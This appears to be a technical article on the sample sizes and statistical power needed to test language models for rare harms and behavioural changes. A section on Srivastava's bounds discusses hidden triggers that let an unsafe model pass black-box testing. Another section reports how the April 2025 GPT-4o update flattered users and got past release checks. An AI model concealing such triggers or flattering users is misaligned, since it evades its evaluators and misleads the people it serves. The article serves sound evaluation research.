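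Kaur also proves that if no suite can have more than 100,000 prompts, a clean record cannot halve the odds that a model has a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. The paper calls this an impossibility theorem, but it depends on that ceiling and on the prompts being independent. A skilled attacker who adapts each prompt to the last response can do better. If such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean independent prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a laboratory has to run the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe and one known to be safe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

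### Counting trials when failures cluster

Rare failures tend to come from a few prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples, while several prompts produced a failure in all three.

Suppose the laboratory again collects ten responses to each of 300 prompts, but the model fails every time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. The overall failure rate is still 0.1%, but the chance that the batch contains no failures is 74%, compared with 5% for 3,000 separate prompts, because all 300 prompts are often ones the model handles safely.

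Published results do not always make clear whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. The rate per response is unknown, because the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

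### Sampling where failures are more likely

All these numbers come from waiting for failures to turn up by chance. If the laboratory knows where to look, it needs far fewer responses. Suppose all the dangerous responses come from the 1% of its traffic that concerns chemistry. An overall rate of 0.1% then means 10% on chemistry prompts, and 29 clean responses to such prompts rule out that rate with 95% confidence. But those 29 responses provide no evidence about the other 99% of traffic, which the laboratory has assumed to be clean.

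Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's responses. The tester draws responses from a second model, called the proposal model, which misbehaves more often than the target model. The tester then gives each harmful response x a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the target model and q(x) is its probability under the proposal model. The sum of these weights divided by the number of all responses drawn is an unbiased estimate of the target model's harm rate, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions.

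In the ideal case, sampling from the proposal takes far fewer responses than plain sampling. Suppose one in 10,000 of the target's responses to some prompt is harmful, and the proposal makes every harmful response exactly 2,000 times as likely, so that 20% of its responses are harmful. A batch of 500 responses from the proposal then contains about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate has a standard error of about 9% of the true rate. Plain sampling needs 1.25 million responses for the same precision.

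Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built proposals for five open models of modest size. Each proposal was a less safe version of the target model, made by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it generates text. The steering partly removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing. To keep the proposal close to the target, they could mix the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the target after the first part of a response. They chose the settings on 10% of the prompts and used them for the rest.

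They tested the method on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the prompts when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts, so single responses are a poor guide. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and 500 samples were enough for harm rates of around one in 10,000.

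The evidence is weaker for the rarest behaviour. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful response on average, and they contain none about 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded prompts with no harmful response from the comparison and acknowledge that their reference values are noisy at very low rates.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied rarer events whose true probabilities they could check independently. They trained the proposal by adjusting the target model's weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this requires no examples of the rare event. For events in which particular tokens appeared in the output, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient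 as plain sampling, even when training is counted.

Yang and colleagues used small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the method took so much sampling. The estimates were also rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within some factor of the true value, and that factor averaged about 16. A gate with a limit of one in a million would therefore need an estimate well below one in ten million to accept a model with much confidence.

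### How importance sampling fails

The main danger is a proposal that rarely produces one kind of harmful response that the target does produce. Suppose the target gives a harmful response one time in 10,000, and 10% of its harmful responses are prose and 90% are computer code. The proposal gives harmful prose in 20% of its responses but harmful code in only one out of 100,000. A batch of 500 will contain about 100 cases of harmful prose and, 99.5% of the time, no harmful code. The estimate is then about one in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the remaining 0.5% of batches, a single harmful code response has a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 1.8%. The average over all batches is correct, but almost every batch underestimates the target's harm rate.

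Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved how many samples the method needs. Let p_A be the target's distribution restricted to harmful responses. The required number is roughly

exp(D(p_A‖q)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is most precise when the logarithm of the weights varies little. With plain sampling, where q = p, the formula reduces to 1/ε. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses this case as its reference point for judging better proposals. In the example with prose and code, the formula gives about 27,000, and even a batch of that size would contain harmful code only about a quarter of the time. With far fewer samples than the formula requires, the estimate usually comes out too low, which for a safety gate is the dangerous direction.

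The samples may not show that an estimate is wrong. Testers often check an estimate by calculating its variance from the observed weights. In the example, the 100 prose responses all have the same small weight, so the estimate looks precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this check is flawed in general because, for any tolerance, an estimate will probably pass it by some fixed sample size, however many samples the problem needs. They suggest looking at how much of the total weight comes from the single largest one, but they also give an example where that fails for the same reason as the variance check fails here, which is that no check on the weights can reveal a kind of response the proposal has not yet produced.

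Importance sampling also requires the model's weights, or at least its word probabilities and a way to make a suitable proposal. A regulator who can only send prompts and read responses usually has neither. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids the separate proposal by sampling from the original model and, during generation, putting more computation into partial responses that look likely to end in the rare event.

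### Lower bounds from a guided search

Nazeri and colleagues replace the statistical estimate with a bound that is certain. For a fixed prompt, a model's possible responses form a tree, in which each branch adds a token (a word or part of a word) with a known probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that response. A search finds some of the harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the true harm rate, because the search may have missed other harmful responses. The search uses the model's internal activations to decide which branches to explore first, and a poor choice can make the bound lower but still correct.

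In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, plain sampling found nothing harmful, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the harm rate ran from 0% to 5.2%. The search proved that the rate was at least four in ten million. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was only about two in 100 trillion.

A positive lower bound can justify rejecting a model but not accepting one, because the search may have missed most of the harm. Even for rejection, a bound of four in ten million is useful only if the permitted probability of harm for that prompt is lower. In most of the experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so the proof covers only the appearance of those words.

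### When test prompts do not resemble use

Both methods estimate harm for one prompt at a time, and small changes in wording can affect the estimate more than any sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 prompts. With rewording, the estimated harm rate for one prompt to Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 100 prompts 100 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the prompts in their original wording and to 61% in the worst rewording.

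They also used the estimates for some of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly rewordings of questions already in the first group. Predicting how a model will respond to new kinds of request is harder.

A clean record on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for a different set. Suppose 1% of the assistant's users write in a language that the test set omits, and the model misbehaves in 20% of its responses to them. The overall rate is then 0.2%, twice the laboratory's limit, but running more prompts from the test set will not reveal it. If the laboratory drew 3,000 prompts from actual traffic, the chance of a clean record would be about 0.25%.

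Kaur tested whether public suites resemble real use by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the suite prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, because the suites are meant to imitate attackers and the collection mostly contains ordinary use. For rare, severe harms, it matters more whether the suites resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

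A statistical guarantee from testing carries over to use only if the test prompts are extremely similar to the prompts in use. The harm rate in use can exceed the rate in testing by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. If the laboratory has shown that the rate in testing is below 0.1% and wants to conclude that the rate in use is below 0.2%, the distance must be at most 0.001. A single kind of request that makes up 0.2% of traffic and is missing from the test set is enough to break this condition. Drawing test prompts from recent traffic therefore helps more than enlarging the test set, although traffic can change after the release.

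### Srivastava's lower bounds

Srivastava studies an extreme form of this mismatch. A model behaves safely except when its input meets a hidden condition, called a trigger, which is rare in testing and may be common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include almost no snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. The bounds use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
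|---|---|
| ε | Probability that a test input meets the trigger condition |
| δ | Probability that an input in use meets it (here δ is not the false acceptance rate) |
| ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | Average loss, from 0 to 1, on inputs without and with the trigger |
| L | The difference between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ |
| m | Number of test queries |
| γ | Quality of a probe: its sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1 |
| ε_R | Largest acceptable error in the estimated risk |
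| η | Probability of exceeding that error |

The risk in use is the average loss, δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀. A passive evaluator draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and estimates this risk. The safe model and the unsafe one respond identically unless an input meets the trigger condition, so with probability (1 − ε)^m the evaluator has no evidence at all about which one it is testing. Their risks differ by δL. By Le Cam's method, the expected error for at least one of the two models is therefore at least

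(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger occurs in 20% of use and always causes harm, so that δL is 0.2. If it occurs in one in 100,000 test inputs, the expected error after 3,000 queries is at least 4.9 percentage points. If it occurs in one in 1,000, the bound falls to 0.25 points, because the evaluator will probably have met the trigger by then. The constant in the bound could be twice as large, since with no data the best guess is the midpoint between the two risks, which is off by δL/2 whichever model is the true one.

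The bound is a weak constraint when test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the model receives in use. In that case ε equals δ, and testers soon encounter any trigger common enough to matter.

An adaptive evaluator chooses each query in the light of earlier responses. Srivastava's bound for this case is

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The proof places the trigger at random among all possible inputs, so any query, however it is chosen, has probability ε of hitting it. The chance of finding the trigger in m queries is then at most mε. But random placement also makes the trigger just as rare in use, on average, so the risk is only εL. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the bound never exceeds 0.025 percentage points, and it is zero from 1,000 queries onward, including at the laboratory's 3,000. The theorem therefore does not show that adaptive testing misses large risks, and it does not cover triggers that a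 tester could guess, such as snow or abusive language. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers.

Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can be unsafe on every input it receives in use and still be practically impossible for any efficient black-box tester to distinguish from a safe one.

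The alternative that Srivastava proposes is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the trigger condition holds. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the risk to within ε_R, with a failure probability of at most η, from

m ≥ 18/(γ²ε_R²) · log(12/η)

inputs from use and the same number from testing, where log is the natural logarithm. For a perfect probe, a tolerance of five percentage points and η = 5%, this is about 39,500 of each.

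The proof contains an error for imperfect probes, because the formula that corrects the loss estimates for the probe's mistakes leaves out how often the probe gives each answer. Suppose a probe has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the trigger occurs in 20% of use and always causes harm. Even if the evaluator measures the losses on inputs from use, the estimated risk settles at about 11% instead of 20%, no matter how many samples they take. A correct formula exists, but it divides by the frequency of the trigger, so the evaluator needs many more samples when the trigger is rare.

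Comparing the probe with black-box testing is also unfair, because the probe gets inputs from use and Srivastava's black-box evaluators do not. An evaluator who has such inputs and can judge the model's responses to them can estimate the risk without a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the average loss over 738 responses is within five percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence. A probe would help if the evaluator could run the model on inputs from use but could not judge the responses, for example because the harm appears only later.

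## When the kind of change is not known in advance

If the laboratory knows Q, or at least the direction of the change, such as "more unacceptable responses", it can choose the best test in advance. If it only wants to know whether the update changed the assistant's responses at all, its test has to detect every distribution at a total variation distance of at least ε from the reference.

Suppose the assistant has 1,000 equally likely answers to a prompt, and the update makes 500 of them 20% more likely and the other 500 20% less likely. The distance is 0.1. A tester who knows which answers became more likely can count the responses that fall among those 500. Their share rises from 50% to 60%, which about 150 responses are enough to detect with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If the tester doesn't know which answers became more likely, there are about 10²⁹⁹ possible ways to divide the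 answers into two halves, and the best test needs about 2,800 responses.

### Identity testing and closeness testing

In identity testing, the tester knows the reference distribution exactly and samples only the modified model. In closeness testing, the tester knows neither distribution and samples both models. Both tests should pass a model whose distribution is identical to the reference and flag one whose distribution is at least ε away. A developer who has the reference model's weights can calculate the probability of any response and so can use identity testing, while a regulator who can only collect responses has to use closeness testing.

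For k possible outputs, identity testing takes on the order of

√k/ε²

samples. Closeness testing takes on the order of

max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²)

samples from each model, as Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved. Both rates are correct up to a constant factor, so some test needs only a fixed multiple of the stated number and no test can do with less than a fixed fraction of it. Estimating the whole distribution to the same accuracy takes on the order of k/ε² samples, which is far more when k is large.

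### Counting matches

The √k comes from counting pairs of samples that match. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) analyses this test for a reference that makes all k outputs equally likely. Two samples from this reference match with probability 1/k. Any unevenness in the output probabilities makes matches more likely, and a distance of ε from the reference raises the probability of a match to at least (1 + 4ε²)/k.

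A batch of n samples contains about n²/2 pairs, so an unchanged model produces about n²/(2k) matching pairs, with a standard deviation of about n/√(2k). The change adds at least 2n²ε²/k matching pairs, which exceeds the standard deviation once n passes roughly √k/(2.8ε²). In the example with 1,000 answers, an unchanged model produces about 3,860 matching pairs in 2,780 responses, with a standard deviation of 62, and the changed model produces about 155 more. By then, each answer has appeared fewer than three times on average, so the test detects a change long before the samples could show which answers became more likely.

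Real reference distributions are uneven, but this increases the number of samples needed by only a constant factor. If one answer has a probability of 3%, the tester can replace it with 30 labels of 0.1% each and pick one of them at random whenever the answer appears. Doing this for every common answer makes the reference distribution roughly uniform.

The constants in the proofs are a poor guide to real sample sizes. The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantees the right decision three times in four with 800√k/ε² samples. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives the sharp constant for large k, which works out at about 0.88 for 5% false alarms and 80% power. (Both papers state their formulas in terms of the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.)

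The same formula gives the number of categories into which the laboratory can sort its 3,000 responses. If the categories are equally likely, the laboratory can use about 1,160 of them to detect a change of 0.1, but only about 70 to detect a change of 0.05. Halving the size of the change divides the number of categories by 16.

### Why no test does much better

The lower bound for identity testing extends Le Cam's method from one changed model to a random choice among many. The k outputs are grouped into pairs, and a coin flip for each pair decides which output becomes more likely and which less. A test that works for every changed model must also work for one chosen this way. Averaged over the coin flips, each output still has probability 1/k, so only pairs sampled more than once give any evidence. These are scarce until n reaches about √k, for the same reason that a small group of people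 rarely includes two with the same birthday. Each repeated pair is also weak evidence, because the change makes two samples only 1 + 4ε² times as likely to match. Detecting so small an excess multiplies the required n by a further 1/ε², to about √k/ε².

Closeness testing is harder because of rare outputs. In the lower-bound example of Chan and colleagues, both models give most of their probability to the same fairly common outputs, and each spreads the remaining ε over its own rare outputs. A tester who knew the reference would flag the first output that the reference cannot produce, which takes about 1/ε samples. This is impossible with samples alone, since most rare outputs appear only once in either batch. The only detectable difference is that some rare outputs repeat within one model's batch but never across the two, and random variation in how often common outputs repeat obscures this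 pattern until the batches reach about k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) samples.

### From a yes/no score to a whole answer

The next table gives both rates without their constants. The single token comes from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 tokens, according to *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

| Output | k | Identity, ε = 0.1 | Closeness, ε = 0.1 | Identity, ε = 0.01 | Closeness, ε = 0.01 |
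|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no score | 2 | 140 | 140 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| One token | 128,256 | 36,000 | 55,000 | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| 50-token answer | 2.5 × 10²⁵⁵ | 5 × 10¹²⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁷¹ | 5 × 10¹³¹ | 9 × 10¹⁷² |

For the yes/no score, the rate of 14,000 is close to the 15,450 responses needed to detect a rise from 50% to 51%. Detecting the laboratory's rise from 2% to 3% took only 1,400 responses. The rates are for the hardest reference distribution, and an uneven one, such as the laboratory's split of 2% and 98%, often requires fewer responses.

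The figures for one token are also higher than necessary in practice. Many assistants sample only from the 20 or so most likely tokens, and with k = 20 the identity rate at ε = 0.1 falls to about 450. Testing whole answers is still infeasible, because 20 candidates for each of 50 tokens give about 10⁶⁵ possible answers and a rate of about 3 × 10³⁴. Even if an assistant chose between only two equally likely tokens at each step, the test would need over three billion responses.

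Usama and Qadir found that a gate also needs some tolerance for harmless variation. Chan and colleagues point out that a test that has to pass small changes and flag large ones needs on the order of k/log k samples, where k is the number of possible answers. For the 50-token answer, that is more than 10²⁵² samples, roughly the square of the number needed without tolerance, which was already impossible to collect.

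### What the structure of a language model makes possible

These rates assume that the tester sees only complete responses and knows nothing about how the model produced them. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time, each from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it (the prefix). Price and colleagues use this structure to estimate the total variation distance between two models.

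The method is simplest when the tester can read the token probabilities. Multiplying them along a response x gives its probability P(x) under one model and Q(x) under the other. The distance is then the average of

max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

over responses drawn from the first model. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality 150 responses are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. Counting every next-token prediction as a query, the theorem's procedure uses 22,500 queries for 50-token answers. The number grows as T/ε², where T is the length of the answer, and does not depend on the size of the vocabulary.

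Price and colleagues also prove that this rate is the best possible up to a constant factor. In their hard case, each difference between the models is at the last token of a secret path, and checking whether a path contains a difference takes on the order of T queries.

If the interface returns only sampled tokens, the tester can still submit the same prefix many times and estimate the probabilities from the tokens it returns. This takes about T²c/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where c is the largest number of candidates for any token. With T = 50 tokens, c = 20 candidates and ε = 0.1, that is about five million sampled tokens. The proven lower bound is smaller by about a factor of T, and the gap between the two bounds is still open.

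An intermediate case is an interface whose probabilities vary slightly from call to call because the server processes requests in different batches. If σ is the relative error of one reading, the count is about (T + T²σ²)/ε². In one setting, Price and colleagues measured a σ of 0.019, which by the formula adds only 2% to the count for 50-token answers but about 70% for 2,000-token answers.

Choosing the prefix is a limited form of conditional sampling, in which the tester names any set of outputs and receives a sample from that set. With full conditional sampling, about 1/ε⁴ queries are enough to estimate the distance to a known distribution, however many outputs there are (*Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model*, 2025). A model has no practical way to sample from an arbitrary set of responses, but it can continue a given opening. *Tight simulation of a distribution using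 conditional samples* (2025) calls the set of all strings with a given opening a prefix condition.

Two papers test complete responses and assume instead that the reference has a known structure. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) assumes that the tester has the reference as a compact set of rules for generating strings, equivalent to a finite automaton with weighted transitions. The tester uses these rules to calculate a length that the reference rarely exceeds. Only finitely many strings are within that length, so the tester can compare the two distributions over them with a standard tolerant test. The method needs on the order of √k/ε² + k/log k samples, where k is the number of strings up to the chosen length.

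That is feasible for short strings over a small alphabet. With four letters and a maximum length of ten, the formula gives roughly 220,000 samples at ε = 0.1. But k grows exponentially with length, so the method offers no advantage for ordinary text.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) try to connect this test to language models in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. They describe how to approximate a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton and then apply essentially the same test, with the same exponential complexity. They have not run it on a real transformer. The theorems in both papers are also stated too strongly. According to them, the test accepts every model closer than ε and rejects every model farther away, but no finite sample can separate distances just below ε from distances just above it. The tolerant test that both papers rely on separates only distances below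 ε/3 from distances above ε.

| Source | What the tester can do | Order of the count | 50-token answer, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical identity testing | Collect complete responses; reference known | √k/ε² | 5 × 10¹²⁹ responses |
| *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*; *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* | Collect complete responses; reference known as an automaton | √k/ε² + k/log k | Over 10²⁵⁰ responses |
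| Price and colleagues | Choose prefixes and sample the next token, for both models | T²c/ε² | 5 million tokens (c = 20) |
| Price and colleagues | Choose prefixes and read token probabilities, for both models | T/ε² | 22,500 predictions, with constants |

### A distance that harmless changes can produce

The laboratory has the weights of both models, so it can use the method that needs the fewest responses. It can draw a new prompt for each response, and the result is then the average distance between the models over its traffic. The method needs no judge, and 150 responses are a small fraction of the laboratory's budget.

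A small distance would limit how much any kind of response could have increased, including kinds nobody had thought to check. For example, if the distance were 0.01, the rate of unacceptable responses could have risen by at most one percentage point. Estimating the distance to within 0.01 takes about 15,000 responses.

But long answers can be far apart for harmless reasons. Price and colleagues ran the same small Qwen model, with identical weights, on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. For 500-token answers to one prompt, the estimated distance was 0.586. Rescoring the same answers in batches of 256 and 1,024 instead of 512 gave estimates of 0.363 and 0.423. Small differences add up over a long answer, so a difference of 0.2% per token can produce a distance of about 0.6 after 500 tokens.

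A distance of 0.586 is consistent with almost any change in safety, and an update meant to change the assistant's style will probably also produce a large distance. The method therefore suits short outputs and changes that are not meant to affect behaviour, such as compression. For an ordinary update, the laboratory already knows that the responses have changed and needs to find out whether they have become worse.

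### What a test of chosen features cannot see

So the laboratory has to decide which features of the responses to test. A feature sorts responses into a few groups, such as "refusal" and "not a refusal", or ranges of a toxicity score. This reduces the number of possible outputs, k, from an astronomical number to a handful, so the test needs far fewer samples.

Sorting samples into bins can never increase the distance between two models, and it can reduce it to zero. Kipnis gives an example from checking probability forecasts, where a sound model's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The faulty model's scores are alternately too common and too rare by up to 20%, in 50 regular cycles across that range. If the tester uses 50 equal bins, each bin covers exactly one cycle, the excesses and shortfalls cancel, and no number of samples will reveal the fault. With 5,000 samples and a total error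 of 10%, the formula allows up to 303 bins, which preserve about 96% of the difference. With many more bins, each contains too few samples and the test loses power again.

The laboratory's judge sorts responses into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose the update makes a third of the responses flattering, and the judge classes flattery as acceptable. The two models then have the same rate of unacceptable responses, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags the update 5% of the time, whether the laboratory judges 3,000 responses or three million. Kernel tests, which compare responses by a measure of similarity, do not need a list of features, but their power depends in much the same way on which differences the measure reflects.

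The number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the number of features tested. If the laboratory tests 20 yes/no features on the same responses and allows each a false alarm rate of 0.25%, the overall rate stays at or below 5%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in any one of them with 80% power then takes about 2,900 responses, compared with 1,400 for a single feature, which is still within the budget. For 100 features it takes about 3,650. The laboratory also needs more judgements per response, but thinking of the right features beforehand is harder.

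### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this difficulty with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

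OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. The company ran evaluations on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It also gave the update to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for a release tracked sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

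More data from the same checks would not have helped. A larger dataset would only have measured mathematics and coding more precisely, and a larger A/B test might well have made matters worse by making the favourable result look more certain. The test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update's training shared this bias because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, which the company thinks probably amplified the shift.

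A general test for any change in the responses would not have shown whether the update was unsafe either. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o aimed at personality and helpfulness, and such a test should flag all of them.

The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model before release and had no fixed list of features to check. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company weighed these few subjective impressions against favourable numbers and released the update. It now calls that decision wrong, and has said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

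Informal testing of this kind has no known false alarm rate or detection power, but it can suggest a feature for a proper test. Suppose the testers had thought that the model flattered users more, and that 10% of the old model's responses were flattering. Detecting a rise to 15% with 80% power would take only about 250 judged responses. These would have to be new, because the responses that gave the testers the idea would be biased towards confirming it.

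## Tests run on language models and the power they reached

The sample sizes so far have come mostly from formulas, but researchers have also run tests on real language models. They usually wanted to find out whether a company that offers a model through an API (an interface through which other programs send prompts and receive responses) still serves the model it advertises. The laboratory doesn't need such a test to learn that its update changed the assistant, because it already knows that. It could still use one after approval to check that its servers run the version it approved, and a regulator could use one to check that a certified model is still in service.

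### Comparing two batches of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, described the test that most later papers use as a baseline. The tester needs only text: responses to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two batches. It depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two responses are:

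MMD = average similarity within the first batch + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity across the batches.

If both batches come from the same distribution, responses are as similar across the batches as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose each response is "yes" or "no", the similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the share of "yes" falls from 90% in the old model to 80% in the new one. Two responses match 82% of the time within the old model, 68% within the new one and 74% across the two, so the MMD is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02.

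A kernel that counts only exact matches between whole responses could detect any difference, given enough samples. But two 50-token answers almost never match, which is why the worst-case rates for whole answers were so high. Gao and colleagues instead use the Hamming string kernel, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. This kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position. If one model answers a pair of questions with "yes yes" or "no no" and another with "yes no" or "no yes", each half the time, the MMD is zero and the test can't detect the difference with any number of samples.

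Two batches from the same model rarely have an MMD of exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large the MMD gets by chance. A permutation test pools the two batches, shuffles them, splits them into two new batches of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD. After, say, 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share with an MMD at least as large as the original. If the models are identical, the original split is another random split, so flagging p-values below 5% gives a false alarm rate of about 5%. For their main results, Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 fresh pairs of batches from the reference model instead of shuffling, which takes more reference samples but can give more power.

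The experiments covered five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the 25 prompts asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. The tester collected an average of ten responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, from both the reference model and the model being tested. The changes were a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) and quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower against 16-bit weights than against 8-bit or 4-bit ones.

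Power varied widely around the median, depending on the model. The power to detect 8-bit weights was 100% for Llama-3 70B and 8% for Llama-3.1 8B. For Gemma-2 9B, one of three models added in a further experiment, it was 6%, about the same as the false alarm rate.

The test also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on one subject therefore detectably changes responses on others, so a tester does not have to guess which subject was used for fine-tuning.

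In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, where an endpoint is one company's service for one model. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful and used a false alarm rate of 1%. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

### Using probabilities instead of words

A sampled token carries little information about the probabilities it was drawn from. If a token has a probability of 30%, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 sampled responses. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which give those tokens' probabilities directly, though the values vary slightly between calls.

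*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on log probabilities. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x" ten times to each of two versions of a model and requests one output token each time. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two versions' mean log probabilities for each token, averaged over all the tokens returned. A permutation test gives the p-value. Across both versions, a test uses 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens, compared with about 29,000 and 20,000 for Model Equality Testing.

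The TinyChange benchmark compares the tests on small changes, using 58 altered versions of each of five models. The alterations include fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 examples, deleting some of the weights, and adding random noise to the weights. The AUC measures performance as the probability that the test statistic is larger for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Log-probability tracking had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when a thousandth of the weights were deleted, while Model Equality Testing reached it only when half were deleted.

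Comparing the two versions' accuracy on 100 algebra questions is simpler than log-probability tracking and did nearly as well. Its AUC was 0.878, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap widely. The clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over this method is therefore that it uses far fewer input tokens, about 1/7,500 as many.

Tests with the same average AUC can have different average power. A test that always detects 80% of the altered versions and does no better than chance on the rest has an average AUC of 0.9 and an average power of 81% at a 5% false alarm rate. If the test statistic is instead normally distributed and every alteration shifts it by the same amount, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a power of 57% at the same false alarm rate.

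The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Run every hour, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year per endpoint, so they flagged a change only when the statistic exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and also passed a fixed minimum. The false alarm rate of this rule is unknown because nobody could confirm the changes. Two of the providers the researchers asked did not reply, and two others declined to give details.

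### Why the choice of prompt matters

When an API returns only text, a well-chosen prompt can make up for much of the missing information. A language model scores every possible next token, and at temperature T the odds between two tokens are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Suppose an update shifts this gap by 0.05. The table shows how many sampled tokens a tester needs to detect the shift with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, if the tester knows the original probabilities and the direction of the shift.

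| Temperature | Two tokens tied before the update | Gap of 1 before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 12,400 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 390,000 |
| 0.01 | 5 | Too many to collect |

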